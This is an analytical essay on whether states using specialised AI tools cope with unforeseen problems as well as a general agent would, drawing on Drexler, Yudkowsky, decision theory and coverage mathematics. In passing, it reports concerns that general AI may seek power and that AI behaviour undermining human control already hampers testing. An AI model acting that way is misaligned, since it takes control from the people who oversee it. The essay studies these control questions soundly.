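# Can a state with specialised AI tools handle the problems it did not foresee?

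## The argument that a general agent copes better with surprise

A government can use many specialised AI systems, each better than any person at one kind of work, or rely on a single general system that takes on whatever work comes up. Some researchers recommend that states build only specialised systems, because general ones that act on their own are harder to control. Critics reply that such a state would be in trouble when faced with a problem nobody had planned for. They argue that a general system could start on the new problem at once, and might find a course of action that no specialised system was built to look for.

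A *tool* is an AI system that its makers built for one bounded kind of task and that acts only when someone gives it such a task. Translation is a good example because, as Eric Drexler explains in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the job ends once the system has turned the text it was given into a new one. A tool may still draw on broad knowledge to do its one kind of task. A translation system, for instance, may translate better for having absorbed a good deal of history, chemistry and engineering.

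A *tool portfolio* is the set of tools a state holds at a given time, together with the people who direct them. It is fixed if the state is not adding tools. Drexler lists services that he expects developers to build as largely separate systems, including theorem proving, aircraft design, computer hacking, computer security and military strategy. A defence ministry with those five systems, and the officers and analysts who decide which tasks to give them, would have a tool portfolio.

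A *general agent* is one AI system that can take on many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not build it for, and pursue a goal through many steps. Claude Code, which users direct from a computer's command line, is an early example. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes it as general-purpose because it supports a wide range of tasks by editing files, running commands and using the internet. The language model at the centre of such an agent picks an action, receives the result, and uses it to pick the next action. A self-driving car also takes many steps, but it is not a general agent because it only drives.

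The case for building only tools is mostly about control. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he locates the danger in having all three at once. A tool can be extremely capable without that combination. Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight, and he thinks such systems can be a source of defence and national power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI behaviour which undermines human control is already a major obstacle to testing. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, also points out that bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs make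 it practical to check a narrow tool before anyone depends on it.

### Bees, beavers and the engineer

The claim that a general agent copes better with surprise draws on an account of intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He first published the account as a blog post, which *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* dates to 28 October 2008. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a later version in three steps.

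He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization power is the ability to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had a lot of it, since it could steer the board toward positions it scored as wins while Kasparov pushed the other way. But Deep Blue was limited to chess, much as bees are limited to building hives and beavers to building dams. A human engineer can work across domains, for example by looking at both and designing a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across domains, since it produced both animals, but an engineer finds designs faster and with less computation.

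In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quotes two other definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, while Ray Kurzweil looks for the best use of limited resources, including time. Yudkowsky wants a definition that includes both breadth and efficiency. Both matter to a state facing a surprise, because a system that could master any new field but took fifty years to do it would be no help in an emergency.

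The engineer in the example has two abilities that are easy to confuse. She learns a craft by looking at it, without training, and she applies a structure from one craft to another. Someone could be good at the first and poor at the second. The argument about states depends on some of both.

A definition cannot show that a general agent would outperform a well-equipped state. Yudkowsky offers his as part of his own theory and says he devised it for other purposes. Some of what he writes supports the case for a state with tools. He uses the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and nothing in the definition requires the optimizer to be a single machine, so a government with its staff and tools could also fit it. He also counts natural selection as a powerful cross-domain optimizer, though it is slow and arrived at hives and dams by producing a different animal for each. A state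 that orders new tools is doing something similar with foresight, so how it compares with a general agent depends a great deal on how long each new tool takes.

Drexler argues that many AI services, each doing bounded work, can together provide general capability without a general agent. One of these services is developing new services, so people can get new ones as needs arise.

### The four premises

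Applied to a state that holds only tools, the argument has four premises:

1. Important problems will arise that no tool in the portfolio covers.
2. A general agent does well on such problems.
3. Some of the best solutions and strategies cross fields, and specialists miss them.
4. The state cannot build the missing tool in time.

The conclusion is that a state with specialised AI tools is at a disadvantage against an otherwise equal state with a general agent. This conclusion is only about problem-solving. Aguirre expects AGI to absorb and seek power rather than grant it to whoever built it. If he is right, the agent that gives a state this advantage may also ruin it. That objection could hold even if all four premises are true.

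If premise 1 were false, the state would already have the right tool for whatever happened, and an agent's ability to take up new work would add little. A finite collection of tools seems unlikely to cover that much. Scott Alexander (2019), in his *Book Review* of Drexler's report, gives the example of a superhuman service for running presidential campaigns, which nobody could ask to design a rocket. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* recommends a narrow tool wherever one is viable, but concedes that in many cases none will be, because the training data do not exist, the task is too novel or the development costs too much. No count supports "many", and a tool that costs too much for a police force may be affordable for a defence ministry, which has a larger budget. Still, the paper makes this concession against its own recommendation, and states probably run into the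 same obstacles at least sometimes.

Premise 2 is easy to accept too quickly. If it were false, the agent would fail on the new problem just as the tools do, and both states would fall back on their people. One reason to believe it is that an agent can actively investigate a problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes a system that predicts without pursuing goals, considers the worry that an AI must be active to be competitive: it must run experiments, gather information, ask targeted questions and adapt as it goes. These abilities should help most with an unfamiliar problem. The paper replies that a predictor may query a database or run a simulation as long as this only reduces the error on the question at hand. This answers the objection that a non-agent can't use instruments, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about competition, because the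 paper leaves the design of a full agent outside its scope.

Alexander considers premise 2 in terms of training. He notes that some domains, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples. People manage in these domains with something like common sense, which presumably comes from understanding thousands of other domains. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such tasks may need new kinds of AI, with fairly complete models of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but denies that these need to be agents. Alexander leaves open whether Drexler is right. If he is, a state could get much of the benefit from a broad adviser that only answers questions, though a system that reasons about any subject its users raise is no longer obviously a tool.

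There are also grounds for doubting premise 2 outright. Drexler separates learning from competence: we call a child intelligent for how well she learns and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. A general learning method makes it possible to acquire any particular skill, but acquiring it still takes time and information, which a crisis may not supply. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adds that general intelligence is not a single quantity, and that even the most capable systems should sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. Excellent results on familiar tests are therefore weak evidence about the unfamiliar case. (The same paper warns against the opposite mistake of treating one silly error as proof that a system lacks general intelligence.)

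Premise 3 extends the agent's claimed advantage to problems that the state's tools already cover. If the premise were false, the best answer to each problem would lie inside the field the problem came from, and an agent would do better only where no tool existed. If it is true, a tool may return a sound answer that is much worse than one from another field. The state may not notice, because when an answer works, as when a dam holds water, no one has a reason to consult experts in other fields.

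Rivalry makes this worse, because a state's adversary has every reason to move the contest to areas where the state's tools don't apply. Deep Blue could search the chessboard better than Kasparov, but its search didn't cover an opponent reaching for the power switch. The point about translation counts against premise 3. A dam-designing tool that had learned from all of engineering and biology might well propose a honeycomb, but it would not suggest that the town move uphill if its task was to design dams.

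If premise 4 were false, the state would suffer little harm even if premises 1 and 2 were both true. It would meet a new problem, order a tool, and have it working before the damage mounted. Drexler's position challenges this premise most, and "in time" has to mean in time for the particular problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred serious problems reach a government over ten years and its tools cover ninety-five of them. If a new tool takes a week and the other five problems can each wait a month, the state loses almost nothing. But if a new tool takes two years and one of the five is an epidemic that peaks after six months, the tool will come too late, and the state's success with the ninety-five will make up for little of the harm.

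Premise 4 is also about more than speed, because faster development may not help where the data for a tool do not exist. Nor does building tools quickly solve the problem in premise 3 unless somebody first recognises that a new tool is needed.

### People with tools

The general intelligence in the story of the bee and the beaver is a human being, and a state without a general agent still employs many human beings. Civil servants, soldiers and scientists learn new fields and borrow methods from old ones. When no tool covers a problem, they can use their tools on the parts they recognise and improvise the rest. The story shows that a person can do things that no narrow specialist can, but the state has both, so the relevant comparison is between a general agent and people with specialised tools.

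Premise 2 then has to be stronger than its wording suggests. The agent has to handle an unforeseen problem better than able people who have superhuman help with every part of it that their tools happen to cover. An agent roughly as good as a competent official might well do worse than they would. But Aguirre imagines superintelligent systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people and hold far more information in view at once. Compared with such a system, the people would be the slowest part of the portfolio.

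The harm from slowness would depend on the decision. Drexler grants that in markets and on battlefields, the advantage of faster reactions can push people to give AI systems tactical control. He thinks strategic decisions are different because speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they receive. That is plausible for a decision that takes months, but less reassuring for an event that is both new and fast, such as an unfamiliar kind of attack on a power grid, where people have to work out what is happening while the damage is being done.

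A general agent can have breadth without giving up specialist skill. Agents like those *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* describes use outside software and even other agents, so a state that owned one could connect it to the same translation, design and security systems that its rival uses. The state would also have its own officials. If both states had the same tools, the agent's advantage would have to come from directing them better than people can when the problem is new.

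## What makes a problem novel

Every problem is new in some respect. Next winter's influenza will differ a little from last winter's, and health ministries expect that. The argument for a general agent is about problems that differ much more from what planners prepared for.

Problems can be divided into three grades of novelty. A *new instance* is another case of a kind of problem already on the planner's list, such as another flood on a river that floods every few years. A *new combination* joins listed kinds of problem that the planner never put together, such as a flood during a cyberattack on the pumping stations. An *unlisted kind* is a problem with some essential part that is not on the list. New combinations and unlisted kinds are both *unforeseen contingencies*, meaning situations missing from the planner's list, as opposed to situations she listed but thought unlikely.

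### Telling the grades apart

An entry as vague as "something goes badly wrong" covers every disaster, so no disaster would count as new. The grades therefore need a rule about how detailed each entry on the list has to be. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice contains a good one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, explain that a state of the world is complete in Savage's sense if the decision-maker knows exactly what each possible action would lead to in that state.

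They illustrate this with a man who can buy an umbrella, save his money or invest it in Haiti. He has thought about rain but not about a revolution. His two entries, "rain" and "no rain", are enough to value the umbrella, which is worth 5 units to him if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. The investment gains 10 units without a revolution and loses 100 with one. He can't value it with these entries, because a revolution could happen whether or not it rains.

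This suggests a way to classify a problem using the planner's list as it stood before the event. If she could have predicted from a single entry roughly what each action open to her would lead to, with only some quantities left to measure, the problem is a new instance. If no single entry was good enough, but she could have written a good one by joining entries she already had, it is a new combination. If a good entry needed something that was not on her list, it is an unlisted kind.

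A new virus from a known family is often a plain new instance. If it spreads and kills much as its relatives do, the planner already knows what testing, isolating the sick and developing a vaccine would achieve. But suppose that people pass the virus on for a week before they feel ill, and that none of its relatives spread this way. The old entry is then wrong about what isolating the sick would achieve. If the list also contains an unrelated disease that spreads silently in this way, the planner could have combined the two entries, so the virus is a new combination. Its grade may also differ between officials, because silent spread matters a great deal to the people who run a quarantine and much less to vaccine designers, who in 2020 could draw on earlier work with related coronaviruses.

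A similar case is a familiar weapon with an unfamiliar guidance method, such as a small attack drone that its operator steers through a thin cable instead of by radio. The planner's list has an entry for drone attacks, and her main response is to jam the radio link. Although the weapon is recognisably a drone, it isn't a new instance of that entry, because the entry is wrong about what jamming would do. If she has also listed missiles steered by wire, she could have worked out that jamming would fail. If she has never heard of steering by wire, the drone is an unlisted kind for her, even if engineers elsewhere know the method well.

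A problem's grade is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), an economic theory of how people revise their beliefs when they discover new possibilities, gives an example from France's attempt to build the Panama Canal. French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about standing water, mosquitoes and yellow fever, so by the test the problem was only a new combination, but they did not see the connection and helped to spread the disease.

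Karni and Vierø give two more cases that are harder to grade. They class syphilis as a new consequence that expanded the Europeans' universe, as the discovery of the Americas did. But Europeans already knew about venereal disease, so the grade of syphilis depends on how well the old precautions and remedies worked against it. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, is hard to grade because it was a new way of producing electricity and explosions, which were both familiar. A ministry that lists only outcomes can therefore miss a rival's new way of producing one of them.

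### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

A state can foresee a problem and still find it hard to plan for. In 1921 the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight argued that people behave differently when they know the probabilities, which is *risk*, and when they don't, which is *uncertainty*. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) recall this distinction in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* to move beyond it. A ministry with a century of flood records faces risk, while one worried about a coup in a neighbouring country faces uncertainty, because it knows what might happen but has no good basis for estimating how likely it is. *Unawareness* differs from both because the planner has not thought of the possibility at all. The ministry can order a tool for dealing with a coup without knowing the odds of one, but it can't order a tool for a problem nobody there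 has thought of.

Dekel and colleagues argue in their 1998 survey that being unaware of an event differs from assigning it a probability of zero, and they offer a way to tell the two apart. Suppose someone tells the planner that an event "might or might not happen". The remark contains no information, so it should not change her decision if she has already considered the event and ruled it out, but it may if she had never thought of the event. The survey adds that an unforeseen contingency need not be inconceivable, since the planner might have thought of it with more time.

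More time can't make a list complete, though. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, stated this as an "impossibility theorem" in a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises". He wrote that a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", however rigorous his analysis. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things that* (2020) reproduces the passage. Schelling was defending war games, in which another player can make a move the planner would not have thought of, and so add it to her list. His theorem also applies to a general agent, so the agent's advantage can't come from having a complete list.

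The standard mathematical models of knowledge leave no room for unawareness, and Dekel and colleagues show why with three assumptions:

1. If the planner is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of her unawareness of it.
2. If she is unaware of something, she does not know it, and she does not know that she does not know it.
3. She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. (This is close to Schelling's point.)

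A further standard assumption is that people know whatever is true in every state of the world. By the third assumption, "the planner does not know that she is unaware of the event" is true in every state, so she knows it. But if she were unaware of the event, the first two assumptions would imply that she does not know it. This is a contradiction, so the model can't contain any unawareness. The problem arises because such models use a single list of states for both what might happen and what the planner thinks might happen, while a model of surprise needs a separate list for each.

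In practice, being unaware of a possibility is hard to separate from thinking it improbable. In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the Pearl Harbor attack, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling describes a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that planners have not considered looks strange to them, so they judge it improbable and see no need to consider it. A ministry can make this mistake even after somebody has mentioned the right possibility.

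### A planner with three emergencies on her list

Suppose a ministry expects one serious emergency next year, and its planner has listed three possibilities. For the same money, she can buy either a specialised tool for each or a single broad system that handles all three less well. The invented figures below show the percentage of damage each purchase would prevent.

| Emergency | Three tools | Broad system |
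|---|---|---|
| Influenza outbreak | 90 | 70 |
| Cyberattack on the ports | 90 | 70 |
| River flood | 90 | 70 |
| Fungus in the grain stores (not on the list) | 10 | 60 |

The planner sees only the first three rows. The tools do better in each of them, so she buys the tools, and better estimates of the relative odds of influenza, cyberattacks and floods would not have changed her choice. When the fungus arrives, her officials use the tools on the few parts of the problem where they help, and prevent 10% of the damage, compared with the 60% that the broad system would have prevented.

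To choose the broad system, she would have needed a view about emergencies missing from her list. Let *p* be the chance that next year's emergency is unlisted, and assume for now that every emergency does the same amount of damage and that the last row is typical of the unlisted ones. On average the tools prevent 90(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 90 − 80*p*, and the broad system prevents 70(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 70 − 10*p*. The broad system is the better purchase when *p* is above 20/70, or about 29%.

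In general, the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the tools' lead on listed emergencies and *b* is the broad system's lead on unlisted ones. It is sensitive to the assumptions. If the broad system were only 5 points behind on listed emergencies, the threshold would fall to about 9%. If unlisted emergencies did three times as much damage as listed ones, it would be about 12%. But if the broad system prevented only 30% of the damage from an unlisted emergency, the planner would need to expect half of all emergencies to be missing from her list.

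So she had to believe that her list was fairly likely to fail and that the broad system would cope reasonably well with a problem she couldn't describe, but she did not have to foresee the fungus. She can get some idea from past emergencies of how often lists like hers fail. Evidence is harder to find for the premise that a general agent, such as the broad system, does well on problems no tool covers.

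The less specialised purchase need not be an AI system. The ministry could hold back some of its money and order a tool once it knows what has gone wrong, in which case *b* depends on how soon the tool arrives. Many institutions already build in this kind of flexibility. Dekel and colleagues point out that contracts assign broad rights instead of naming an action for every event, and that constitution writers are deliberately vague.

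### Paying for flexibility

Decision theorists have tried to say what it means to prepare sensibly for something one can't describe. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility thinks a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and may prefer two sets combined to either one alone.

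Dekel and colleagues explain the idea in their 2001 paper with a person who must choose today the menu for a dinner several months away. If she knew that she would want fish, a menu of fish and steak would be worth no more to her than fish alone. If she prefers the longer menu to either dish by itself, she must be unsure what she will want. Kreps showed that, under mild conditions, such a person chooses as if she valued each menu *x* by the formula

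V(x) = Σₛ maxᵦ U(b, s)

where *b* runs over the dishes on the menu and *s* over her possible future tastes. For each taste she takes the value of the best dish on the menu, and then she adds these values up. Nobody gives her the list of tastes in advance. The theorist works it out from her choices.

The ministry's planner can therefore leave the fungus out of her reasoning. She only needs to consider a situation, whatever its cause, in which the three tools do badly and the broad system does well. Dekel and colleagues describe this as replacing unforeseen events in the world with foreseen possibilities about payoffs.

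With Kreps's method, quite different lists of future tastes can explain the same choices. If someone always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one, her choices show that she expects to want the flexibility, but not which tastes she has in mind. Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by also offering her menus of lotteries over dishes. Under their conditions, her choices then fit essentially one list of tastes, and the size of that list measures how uncertain she is.

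They also drop Kreps's assumption that extra options never hurt. A person may want fewer options so that she can commit herself for strategic reasons, avoid a temptation, or keep a decision simple. A state could decline a general agent for similar reasons, even if it agreed that the agent would give it more options.

It is debatable whether any of this counts as foreseeing the unforeseen, and Dekel and colleagues say they are agnostic. If the planner can list every way her payoffs might turn out, arguably nothing is unforeseen in the sense that matters to her. The approach is most useful to someone who suspects her list is incomplete. A planner without that suspicion would pay nothing for flexibility. Ahn and Sarver compare the flexibility people want beforehand with the choices they later make, and characterise when a person has completely overlooked something that then happens. One could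 study a government similarly, by comparing the tools and reserves it paid for with those it later wanted.

Karni and Vierø describe how beliefs change after the surprise. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, new information rules out some possibilities, and the rest keep their relative odds. "Reverse Bayesianism" adds a new possibility and reduces the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so their relative odds also stay the same. Suppose the planner had put influenza at 50%, a cyberattack at 30% and a flood at 20%. If she now gives the fungus 20% for the following year, the others fall to 40%, 24% and 16%.

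The theory does not supply the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either, which is fair, but a ministry would still have to get the number from somewhere. Keeping the relative odds of the old possibilities fixed is also questionable when the surprise is evidence about them. If saboteurs put the fungus in the grain stores, a cyberattack on the ports should become more likely relative to a flood. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later loosened the theory so that a discovery can rule out old possibilities entirely, but this doesn't cover discoveries that only change their relative odds.

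Their framework also shows how fast the planner's task grows. In it, a state of the world specifies one outcome for every available action, so two actions with two possible outcomes each give four states. Three actions with two possible outcomes each give eight, and two actions with three possible outcomes each give nine. A ministry that learns it could order another tool therefore gains an option but also has more states to consider.

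### New to the system or new to its makers

A problem that surprises the ministry may not surprise the people who built its tools. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes a similar distinction about AI systems. It defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. Generalisation is *system-centric* when the situations are new to the system, and *developer-aware* when they are also new to its developers.

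Suppose the developers of a flood-control tool read about a rare way for a dam to fail and wrote a rule for it. Years later a dam fails that way, and the tool responds perfectly. The failure was new to the tool, but its developers had anticipated it, so the success reflects their foresight. It doesn't show that the tool will also cope with a failure they never imagined. Chollet argues that developers can make a system look adaptable by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data.

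The same caution applies to general agents. A problem missing from a ministry's list may still be fully described in an old engineering journal that the agent's developers used for training. An agent that solves it has helped the ministry, wherever the answer came from, but its success is weak evidence of how it would do on a problem that was new to everyone. Chollet therefore wants testers to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. His ARC benchmark, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, is based on this idea.

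He also grades systems by how much novelty they can handle:

- **No generalisation.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position never meets anything uncertain.
- **Local generalisation, or robustness.** The system handles new cases of a known task, after seeing plenty of examples. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs does this.
- **Broad generalisation, or flexibility.** The system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee.
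- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other intelligent animals.

A new instance requires local generalisation, and an unlisted kind of problem may, in the worst case, require extreme generalisation. Broad generalisation complicates the argument for a general agent, because it lets a bounded tool cope with some unlisted problems within its own field. A self-driving car with this ability, for example, could deal with an obstacle nobody had listed, although it would still only drive. The state also employs people, who are Chollet's main example of extreme generalisation.

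### Where a general agent has most to offer

The argument for a general agent is weakest for new instances, because the state already has a superhuman tool for that kind of problem and an agent could do little more than match it. Extreme cases are an exception. Local generalisation depends on having many examples of the relevant kind, so a tool that has handled a hundred ordinary floods might fail on a flood far higher than any on record.

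Handling a new combination depends a lot on whether anyone sees how the parts fit together. The state has tools for the parts, and once its engineers find the cable in the drone's wreckage, they can probably work out the rest. The doctors in Panama had no such clue. An agent that knew about both mosquitoes and hospital beds might have suspected the bowls of water sooner, but it could also have missed the connection.

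The argument is strongest for unlisted kinds of problem. Nobody bought a tool for the problem, so unless a flexible tool happens to cover it, the state has to rely on its people while it works out what to order. A general agent could start at once. But evidence about agents is also hardest to get for these problems. Testers can keep a problem hidden from an agent and its developers, but they have to think of it first, and by Schelling's theorem they too cannot list the problems that would never occur to them.

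## How many problems a fixed set of tools can cover

*Coverage* is the share of the problems that arise that a tool in the portfolio, or a chain of tools, can solve. The first premise of the argument for a general agent is that a state's coverage will fall short on problems that matter. Judging this premise requires a way to describe what a set of tools covers, and Drexler proposes one in his report on AI services.

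### Tiles and gaps

He imagines a space of all tasks, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services cover larger regions. Full coverage would leave no gaps between the tiles.

Drexler suggests that developers could also build a working system on this idea. It would go through four steps:

1. Software turns each incoming task into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which gives the task its position. The numbers represent the kind of task (vision, planning, language), its subject (a city street, a desert, the surface of Mars), the output the user wants, and any limits on time or computing power.
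2. Developers train embeddings for the services in the same space, so that each service lies close to the tasks it performs well.
3. When a task arrives, the software measures how close the services are and picks one or more of the nearest. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way. In a space with many dimensions it is close to 0 for two random ones.
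4. If no service is close enough, the task has fallen into a gap, and somebody has to adapt a neighbouring service or develop a new one.

The matching takes little computation. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds, which the online retailer Alibaba uses to recommend products. He also describes a translation system in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The networks came to specialise in different aspects of text during training, without anyone assigning the specialities.

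Step 4 is difficult because a search for the nearest service always finds one, even when none fits. For example, the small cable-steered attack drone would probably have an embedding very close to those of ordinary drones, so the software would send the problem to the radio-jamming tool and report no gap. A stricter limit on distance would catch more cases like this, but it would also reject many ordinary problems that the tools could have solved.

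An opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, written after the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, gives the example of a medical system that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease beyond its range. The piece proposes giving each system a model of its own limits, so that it can warn users when a task falls outside them. It also discusses a "Big Switch", which sends each task to the right narrow system. According to the piece, most people in the field consider this inadequate because it doesn't integrate different kinds of thinking as people do. Drexler would treat that integration as one more task. He argues that managing a chemical plant overlaps only a little with the chemistry, finance and engineering it coordinates. That is plausible for a plant whose parts engineers already understand, but less so for an emergency in which nobody yet knows which fields are relevant.

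Drexler does not claim that any fixed set of tiles is complete. He backs up the first layer with services that train new services, which he pictures as large, slow tiles that need data and computing power on first use. Still broader systems for AI research back up those services. A fixed portfolio has only the first layer, and how much the other layers help depends on how long it takes to build a missing tool.

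### What chains of tools add

Officials can also pass the output of one tool to another, so they may be able to solve far more kinds of problem than they have tools. In a flood, a forecasting tool can predict which streets will be under water, a routing tool can plan the evacuation, and a translation tool can put the instructions into residents' languages. Fifty tools allow 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 ordered chains of three different tools, and more than 5.5 million chains of four.

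Most of these chains are useless, because each tool has to be able to use the output of the one before it. If only one ordered pair in ten fits together, and whether one pair fits is independent of whether another does, about 1,176 of the 117,600 chains remain. Chaining also can't supply a step that none of the tools can do, so the three flood tools can't identify a fungus in a grain store, whatever order they are used in.

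The more steps a problem has, the less likely a fixed set of tools is to cover all of them. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being covered by some tool, independently of the other steps. The chance that the tools cover every step of a ten-step problem is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a twenty-step problem it is about 36%. To cover 95% of ten-step problems completely, the state would need tools for about 99.5% of steps.

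The assumption of independence matters a lot, because the steps that tools miss will often belong to the same few problems. One unfamiliar fact can make several tools fail at once. If a crop disease is new, for example, the state might lack a test for it, a forecast of its spread and a treatment. The table compares two portfolios that each cover 95% of steps on average. In the first, the gaps fall at random. In the second, 90% of problems have no gaps, and each step in the other 10% has a 50% chance of being a gap.

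| Missing steps in a ten-step problem | Scattered gaps | Clustered gaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 90.0% |
| One | 31.5% | 0.1% |
| Two | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Clustering the gaps raises coverage, the share of problems the tools can solve alone, from 60% to 90%. If officials can always complete a single step that has no tool, the share solved rises to about 91% with scattered gaps and stays at about 90% with clustered gaps. Most of the problems that remain with scattered gaps lack tools for two steps. Those that remain with clustered gaps lack tools for five steps on average, so officials would have to do half the work without a tool.

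Clustered gaps are probably closer to what a state would face, especially with unlisted kinds of problem, the highest of the three grades of novelty. They also help an adversary looking for a weak spot. But one new tool may close several gaps in a cluster if they share a cause.

The same multiplication applies to a general agent. If it has a 95% chance of getting each step right and can't correct its mistakes, it also completes only about 60% of ten-step problems. To outperform the specialised tools, it would have to do better on the unfamiliar steps, or notice a failure and try something else.

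### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People sometimes cite mathematical theorems to argue that no fixed set of tools could ever be enough. The oldest is the *law of requisite variety*, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. It concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. Suppose that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. If there are twelve disturbances and three possible responses, the regulator must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, which produces at least four different outcomes. In general, *d* disturbances and *r* responses leave at least *d*/*r* outcomes, so achieving a single good outcome every time requires at least as many responses as disturbances.

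Ashby's law proves that a state with too few distinct responses will fail to control some disturbances. But the law sets a minimum number of responses, not tools, and one tool may have a great many responses. A translation system, for example, can produce a different output for every sentence. The condition about outcomes also often fails in practice, since the same high wall keeps out many different floods. And the law applies equally to a general agent, which can't do more than its equipment and authority allow.

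In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which can seem at first to favour specialists. It applies to methods that search for a good option by testing one after another. All such methods do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning results to the options, as long as they never test the same option twice.

To see why, suppose a state has three possible remedies, each of which either works or doesn't. There are eight possible combinations of results, and the theorem gives them equal weight. The first remedy the state tries works in four of the eight, whichever one it picks. If that remedy fails, either of the others works in two of the remaining four. After two trials, the state has found a working remedy in six of the eight combinations, whatever order it chose. A cleverer method can't help, because when all combinations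 are equally likely, the result for one remedy carries no information about the others.

The theorem therefore rules out a method that is better on every possible problem, whether a specialist or a general agent uses it, but a method can still be better on the problems that actually occur. Most of the combinations in the average have no pattern, whereas real problems have plenty. Related fungi, for example, often respond to the same treatment. An agent that learned patterns common to many fields, or a good portfolio, could outperform specialists over a wide range of real problems without contradicting the theorem.

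A recent theorem compares generalists and specialists directly. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) studies which differences between situations a language model has to represent to predict text well. A model *merges* two situations when it treats them as the same. Dalla Riva splits a model's best achievable prediction error into a part that no model could avoid and an excess from merging. The excess is zero exactly when the model merges only situations that its tasks never require it to tell apart.

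Now take several tasks and average them with equal weight. If a generalist has zero excess on the average, it also has zero excess on each task, and so matches every specialist. The proof rests on the fact that an excess can't be negative, so the average is zero only if every part of it is. A specialist that merges two situations which some other task distinguishes has a positive excess on that other task. If the situations are *w*₁ and *w*₂, with probabilities π(*w*₁) and π(*w*₂), then

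excess ≥ (π(w₁) + π(w₂)) × D

where *D* is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions that the two situations call for. This is a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. Suppose that a tool for airport screening merges two viruses because both call for the same checks, and that each virus accounts for 10% of cases. If they have completely different effects in a vaccine trial, *D* is 1 bit, and the screening tool would have an excess of at least 0.2 bits per prediction about the trial.

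The theorem assumes that the generalist is already optimal on the whole mixture. It does not show that training would produce such a system. Being close to optimal on average is not enough, because with fifty tasks, an average excess of only 0.02 bits could include an excess of a full bit on one of them. Dalla Riva also assumes that each model makes the best possible use of what it represents, but notes that real systems may not.

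The theorem compares a generalist with one specialist working outside its field, and a sensible state would avoid using its tools that way. If each tool were optimal in its own field and officials always picked the right one, the state would match the generalist in every field its tools cover.

Dalla Riva proves a limit on how well a model can handle problems outside the training mixture if it is optimal on its training tasks and keeps only the distinctions they need. If a new task depends on a distinction the model dropped, the model must have a positive excess on that task. This could affect both a general agent and the software that matches problems to tools. If that software never needed to distinguish radio control from cable control, it may give both drones the same position, and then no rule about closeness would reveal the gap. The theorem does not account for an agent's ability to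 investigate, which might turn up evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

Dalla Riva illustrated the effect with very small language models. Models that he trained on English, French and German made larger errors on Italian and Finnish, and still larger ones on the Voynich manuscript, a text in an unknown script. In another experiment he trained models on computer code and tested whether they predicted code with correctly matched brackets better than code with scrambled ones. Models scored −0.002, practically zero, when they had seen the code only without brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. A little exposure to a field may therefore improve performance in it a lot, which helps a broadly trained tool as well as a general agent. The models are far too small to be a guide to the size of the effect in current systems.

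### Portfolios that computer scientists have built

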